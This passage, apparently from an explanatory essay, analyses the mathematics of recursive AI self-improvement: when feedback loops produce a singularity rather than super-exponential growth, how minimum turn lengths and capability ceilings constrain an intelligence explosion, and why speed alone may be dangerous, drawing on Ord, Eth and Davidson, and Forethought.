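| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,806 | 1.875 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 10^208 | 1.998 | 11 |
| No end | Never finishes | Finite at every date | 2 | Infinite |

If every turn takes the same time, growth is super-exponential, but capability never becomes infinite in finite time. Capability does become infinite after two years if each turn takes half as long as the one before, even though no turn adds more than the previous one.

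Under Ord's theorem, singular growth requires two conditions. The lengths of all the turns must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and capability must pass every finite level if the turns continue forever. If the turns take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, they shrink towards zero but their total grows without limit, so no gain per turn can produce a singularity. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is about 101 years, and a singularity arrives within that time even if the nth turn adds only 1/n to capability.

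If each turn of the feedback loop has a minimum length, an exponent above 1 produces super-exponential growth but not a singularity. Shrinking doubling times don't establish that a singularity is coming, because they also occur when turns stay the same length and each brings a larger proportional gain than the last.

Ord thinks it very likely that each turn of the self-improvement loop has a minimum length. He estimates that a turn can take decades if it requires replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months if it requires better pretraining, and seconds if an agent only rewrites the software around itself. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of gains if the model itself didn't change. Eth and Davidson count months-long training runs as the other major obstacle to a software explosion. They note that more efficient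 algorithms can shorten those runs and so let progress accelerate for a while, but even they don't expect this to continue indefinitely.

A floor on the length of each turn may matter little until very late. Suppose the first turn takes 26 weeks and each later turn is 10% shorter than the last. With no floor, infinitely many turns would fit into 260 weeks. With a floor of one week, the loop follows the same path for about 250 weeks. If every turn makes AI 10% better, capability grows at a rate of 21% a year at the start. The rate rises until turns reach the floor, and growth is exponential from then on, at about 142-fold a year.

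### Ceilings and speed

Capability may also have a ceiling. Ord separates the limits of intelligence itself from those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, any of which might stop progress much sooner. Progress could even stall because of a weakness in the system that started it. So we can't assume that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level, or anywhere near perfect reasoning. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production, and predicts that all three will eventually reach effective limits. If software reached its limit on today's chips, better chips or more of them could still allow further progress, though those feedback loops would take longer.

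A distant ceiling gives little protection against rapid progress. A system improving 142-fold a year would reach a thousand times its starting level in about 17 months, ignoring any slowdown on the way. Much slower progress could also cause trouble. If AI can't speed up 10% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to at most tenfold. But if progress as a whole ran ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year, and Ord uses this case to warn that speed alone could be dangerous.

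The tenfold figure has to apply to everything that drives AI progress, including hardware. In Forethought's simulations of a software explosion, chips stay fixed, and six years of software progress count as only three years of overall progress. So if software improved ten times faster, one year would bring about five years of overall progress. Forethought doesn't expect overall progress to average 30 times today's pace over a year without a major change in how AI works.
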